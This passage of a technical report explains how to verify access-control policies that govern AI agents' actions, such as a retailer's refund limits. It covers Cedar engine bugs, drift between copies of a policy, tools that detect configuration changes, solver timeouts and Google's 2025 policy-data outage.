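Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine faults that random testing missed. In one, the Rust version mishandled the "in" operator, which determines whether a user belongs to a group. Many permissions depend on this operator, but the generator never produced an input that exposed the mistake. Many of the generated inputs were too simple to test much. In a typical run of the main generator, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false". The team added a second generator that reduced this to 9.7%. Millions of tests without a disagreement are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

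### Faults in the programs around the engine

A company that writes its rules in Cedar may run them on other software. One option is cedar-go, a version in the Go programming language. According to a notice from the security company Aikido (2026), cedar-go misread some records until version 1.6.0. If a record had text fields named "type" and "id", the program treated it as a reference to a user or resource and dropped all the other fields. Suppose the retailer's system sends the engine this record about an order:

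```
{ "type": "online", "id": "1182", "flagged": true }
```

A rule forbids refunds on flagged orders, but the "flagged" field is lost before the engine applies the rule. A solver would have found nothing wrong with this policy, yet the rule fails with an error, as it does when the order record is missing, and no longer blocks the refund.

Other faults occur before the engine receives the request. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) describes one in a program that translates web requests into Cedar actions. The web server used the path in the address to choose what to run, but the translator sometimes also used the query string, the part after the question mark. A caller could therefore add a query string that made Cedar check one action while the server carried out another.

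Some bugs near the engine do not affect its decisions. *CVE-2026-55771* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a Java version of Cedar that compared identifiers incorrectly. Cedar's own decisions stayed correct, but a program that used the faulty comparison for its own checks could get them wrong.

Testing the engine alone would miss the query-string fault. A team also has to send requests, including oddly written ones, through the whole gateway and check what the tools do.

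### When unchanged text gains a new meaning

Fixing an engine can also change what a policy allows. Before version 1.4.1, cedar-go read time-zone offsets backwards, according to another notice from Aikido (2026). Suppose the retailer permits holiday refunds until midnight at the end of December 25 in New York, which is five hours behind universal time (UTC). The developer writes the deadline with the offset −05:00, and the gateway supplies the current time in UTC.

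| Engine | Deadline in UTC | Deadline in New York |
|---|---|---|
| cedar-go 1.4.0 | December 25, 19:00 | December 25, 2 p.m. |
| cedar-go 1.4.1 | December 26, 05:00 | December 25, midnight |

The upgrade gives the agent ten more hours to issue refunds, although nobody has edited the policy. In this case, the wider authority is what the developer intended. But other rules may have come to depend on the faulty behavior, so someone should review the effect before the new engine goes live.

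The usual semantic comparison returns "equivalent" because the two policy texts are identical. Write Allow(P, E) for the requests that engine version E allows under policy P. The team needs to search for a solution to

```
Allow(P, new engine) ∧ ¬Allow(P, old engine)
```

A solver can do this if each engine version has its own translation into formulas. That works when the developers deliberately change what a rule means, but it would not catch the time-zone fault, because the formulas describe how Cedar should behave and the mistake was only in the Go code. To find such a mistake, the team has to run both engine versions on the same requests, much as Cedar's developers compare the model with the Rust version. Good test requests include recent ones from the logs and ones just inside and outside each limit, such as refunds at 1:59 p.m. and 2:01 p.m. Such testing can still miss differences.

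A cloud provider can also change a policy that customers refer to only by name, as AWS did when it let its support role read stored files. The customer's own configuration files stay the same, so to notice the change, the customer has to save the full text of each provider-managed policy and rerun the comparison when a new version appears. The new version is usually in force by then, so the comparison can alert the customer but can't block the change.

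### Copies that drift apart

Companies often enforce the same limit in several places. Suppose the retailer enforces its refund limit in the gateway, in the code that runs the agent's workflow and in the payments server. The retailer lowers the limit from $500 to $300, but nobody updates the payments server.

| Route of a $400 refund | Limits that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow, gateway, payments server | $300, $300, $500 | Refused |
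| Another program calls the payments server directly | $500 | Allowed |

A request that passes through all three layers must satisfy all three, so the lowest limit applies. A test through the gateway therefore shows the new limit working, even though the old one still applies to requests that reach the payments server by another route.

In *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose writing the policy once and generating all the copies from it. Their language was originally used to specify which model should answer a request. In the extended version, a compiler turns one source file into rules for the model gateway, decision steps for agent workflows, checks on tool calls and network settings. If someone changes a threshold in the source, recompiling changes it in every copy. Each copy also carries a hash of the source, so a program can find copies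 that come from an older version.

Only the gateway part runs in production. Chen and colleagues built prototypes of the other parts and tried them with real classifiers, but did not connect the tool-call checks to a running server. They present the work as a position paper and did not measure how often copies diverge or how much their compiler reduces this divergence.

Tests showed that using the same similarity threshold everywhere doesn't guarantee the same decisions. One rule recognizes requests to create a ticket by how similar they are to example sentences. A threshold of 0.70 worked in the workflow tests but had to be 0.65 in the tool-call tests, because tool messages contain names and other data that lower the similarity score. The compiler can analyze exact conditions, such as a user's role, for every possible input, but it can only run test cases on a classifier that looks for personal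 data.

The hash identifies the source from which a copy was generated, but it doesn't change if an administrator later edits the copy by hand. The team could catch such an edit by regenerating the copy and comparing it with the deployed file.

### Noticing changes that skipped review

Monitoring the deployed configuration can reveal edits made outside the normal process. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes storing a hash of the agent's approved prompt, comparing it with the running prompt's hash at every call, and suspending the agent if they differ. *KYA* (2026) describes a system that hashes 18 settings, including the prompt, tools, model and access level. It explicitly excludes changes in the provider's model, the tools' surroundings and the documents that the agent retrieves. AWS recommends using its Config service to trigger alerts when the permissions of cloud roles change.

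A structured record of an agent's tools, credentials and approval steps can also show what changed. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, wrote such records for 13 open-source agents. They then made 33 changes directly in the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their program identified the type of every change. But if an administrator added a tool to an agent and nobody updated its record, comparing records would not reveal the addition.

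Access logs can provide evidence of a rule change even if nobody recorded the edit. *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents P-DIFF, a program that infers a system's rules from the requests the system allowed and refused. P-DIFF builds a tree of questions about each request, such as which folder it concerns, and keeps a timeline of decisions at the end of each branch. When deciding how to split a branch, it favors the split whose timelines switch least often between allowing and refusing requests.

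| Log for files 1 and 2 in one folder | Changes with one shared rule | Changes with a rule per file | What P-DIFF infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 refused, 2 refused, 1 allowed, 2 allowed | 1 | 2 | One rule changed |
| 1 refused, 1 allowed, 2 refused, 2 allowed | 3 | 2 | Two rules changed separately |

Once P-DIFF has a tree, it compares each new decision with the one the tree predicts. If the system allows a request that the tree predicts it would refuse, P-DIFF shows the inferred rule change to an administrator, who decides whether it was intended. P-DIFF also marks requests unlike anything in the log as "unknown" and sends them to the administrator.

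P-DIFF detected 93 of 99 changes in five systems and raised 12 false alarms. On Wikipedia, where the changes were real, it detected all 25 with no false alarms. For the other four systems, the researchers made up 74 changes and calculated what the logs would have shown, and P-DIFF detected 68 of them. The changes it missed mainly involved rules about things that people rarely use, because the log contained too few requests to infer a rule. In 283 of 303 cases, it also correctly traced a suspicious request back to the change that first allowed it.

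P-DIFF's main drawback for checking an agent's permissions is that it cannot detect a change until somebody uses the new permission. If the payments server starts accepting $5,000 refunds, the first alarm may come after a refund has been paid.

*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) describes ACtests, a later tool from some of the same researchers that makes its own test requests. ACtests runs a temporary copy of an application, which can read the real data but not change them, first with the old configuration and then with the new one. It sends the same requests each time and reports any that were refused before and are allowed now, or the reverse.

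The researchers changed access to a tenth of the resources in each of five deployed systems, then compared two ways of choosing the requests.

| System | Affected requests found by replaying the log | Found by generating all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (part) | 80% | 100% |
| Course website | 80% | 100% |
| Research center | 15% | 100% |
| Research group | 11% | 100% |
| Company's web proxy | 0% | 100% |

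The proxy's log covered only 1.4 days, whereas Wikipedia's covered 18 years. These rates look worse than P-DIFF's partly because P-DIFF needs only one revealing request to detect a rule change, while this test counted every affected request. Generating all combinations works only if an administrator can list the users, resources and actions. An agent's tool arguments often have too many possible values to list, so a team would have to pick representative ones. The tests took under ten minutes for four of the systems and 1.2 hours for Wikipedia.

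ACtests also compared 193 public configurations of popular web applications with the official versions. It found 168 vulnerabilities in 72 of them. The maintainers have confirmed 54 and dismissed eight reports as false alarms. In one case, somebody had installed a login extension for the software that runs Wikipedia without adding a rule to block the extension's test script, which let any visitor run code on the server. Comparing only the access rules would have missed this mistake, just as it misses a new tool that an existing rule already permits.

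### When the checker returns no answer

Sometimes the solver that compares two policies stops without an answer, and the comparison returns "unknown". A pipeline can treat this result in two ways:

```
unsafe:  block the edit if the solver finds a witness; otherwise publish
safe:    publish the edit if the solver proves there is no witness; otherwise block
```

The two rules behave identically until the solver fails to return a result, so a team could use the unsafe one for months without noticing. Solvers are most likely to fail on complicated policies, which are also the hardest for reviewers to read.

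Blocking an edit because the solver has not finished its proof leaves the previous policy in force. This only causes a delay if the edit would have given the agent a new tool, but if it would have taken a tool away from an agent that is leaking data, the leak continues. Adding a forbid rule or deleting a permit rule can never allow a new request, so a pipeline can recognize such an edit by its form and publish it without waiting for the solver, unless the edit affects a monitoring program that the company relies on. For other edits, the developer can split the change into smaller parts, give the solver more time or ask a person to approve the change without the proof.

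These delays should be uncommon, judging by the published timings for Zelkova and Cedar. A team with unusually complicated rules may still experience them often, and it should track how often they happen before people get used to overriding the check.

Refusing by default disrupts more work when the engine fails than when a comparison fails, because it blocks every request from every agent instead of a single edit.

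### How faulty policy data stopped Google's services

On June 12, 2025, a faulty policy change at Google caused errors across its cloud services and in products such as Gmail. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the errors to Service Control, which checks whether each request is authorized and within its quota.

| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
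|---|---|
| May 29 | Google released new code for quota checks region by region, but no policy used the code yet |
| June 12, about 10:45 a.m. | A policy change with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds |
| Within 10 minutes | Engineers found the cause |
| Within 40 minutes | They had switched off the new check everywhere |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Recovery finished in the largest affected region, where restarting servers had overloaded the database |

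The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region and kept crashing as it restarted. Google had released the code gradually to catch this kind of fault, but the faulty code ran only when a policy used it, so the gradual release missed it. The policy data then reached every region at once. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), which preserves Google's updates, lists more than 70 affected products, including Google's identity and access management product. Google's status page was down too, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

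Google promised to spread such data gradually, with enough time to find problems before they reach every region. The retailer could do the same by publishing a new policy to one gateway, watching for crashes and unexpected refusals, and then extending it to the rest. This would reveal a broken policy quickly because agents would start to fail. But a widened policy causes no errors, so a gradual release may show no problems while the agent gains access. The team still needs to compare the old and new policies before publishing to the first gateway.

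Gradual release also slows urgent restrictions. If an attacker has taken over an agent, the retailer can't wait a day for every gateway to withdraw the agent's refund permission. The retailer could keep a faster route for prohibitions, but these should still pass a format check first, since a prohibition with blank fields could crash an engine as easily as any other rule.

Google also decided that Service Control should "fail open", so that requests go through when a check breaks. This is reasonable for a quota, because a broken check usually just allows some extra use. It would be dangerous for a refund limit, because anyone who could crash the check could then issue refunds of any size. An agent's gateway could instead keep using the last policy that loaded correctly, though that might restore a permission the team had just withdrawn. If the gateway has no trustworthy policy, it should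 refuse refunds and other risky actions, but perhaps still let agents read public product descriptions.

On February 27, 2026, a similar failure affected AI services directly. According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change overloaded the safety filter that serves all Gemini models, and customers received errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. The errors also affected Google's products for building customer-service agents. Engineers restored the service by returning to the previous configuration and adding capacity, and Google said it would require validation checkpoints during future releases.
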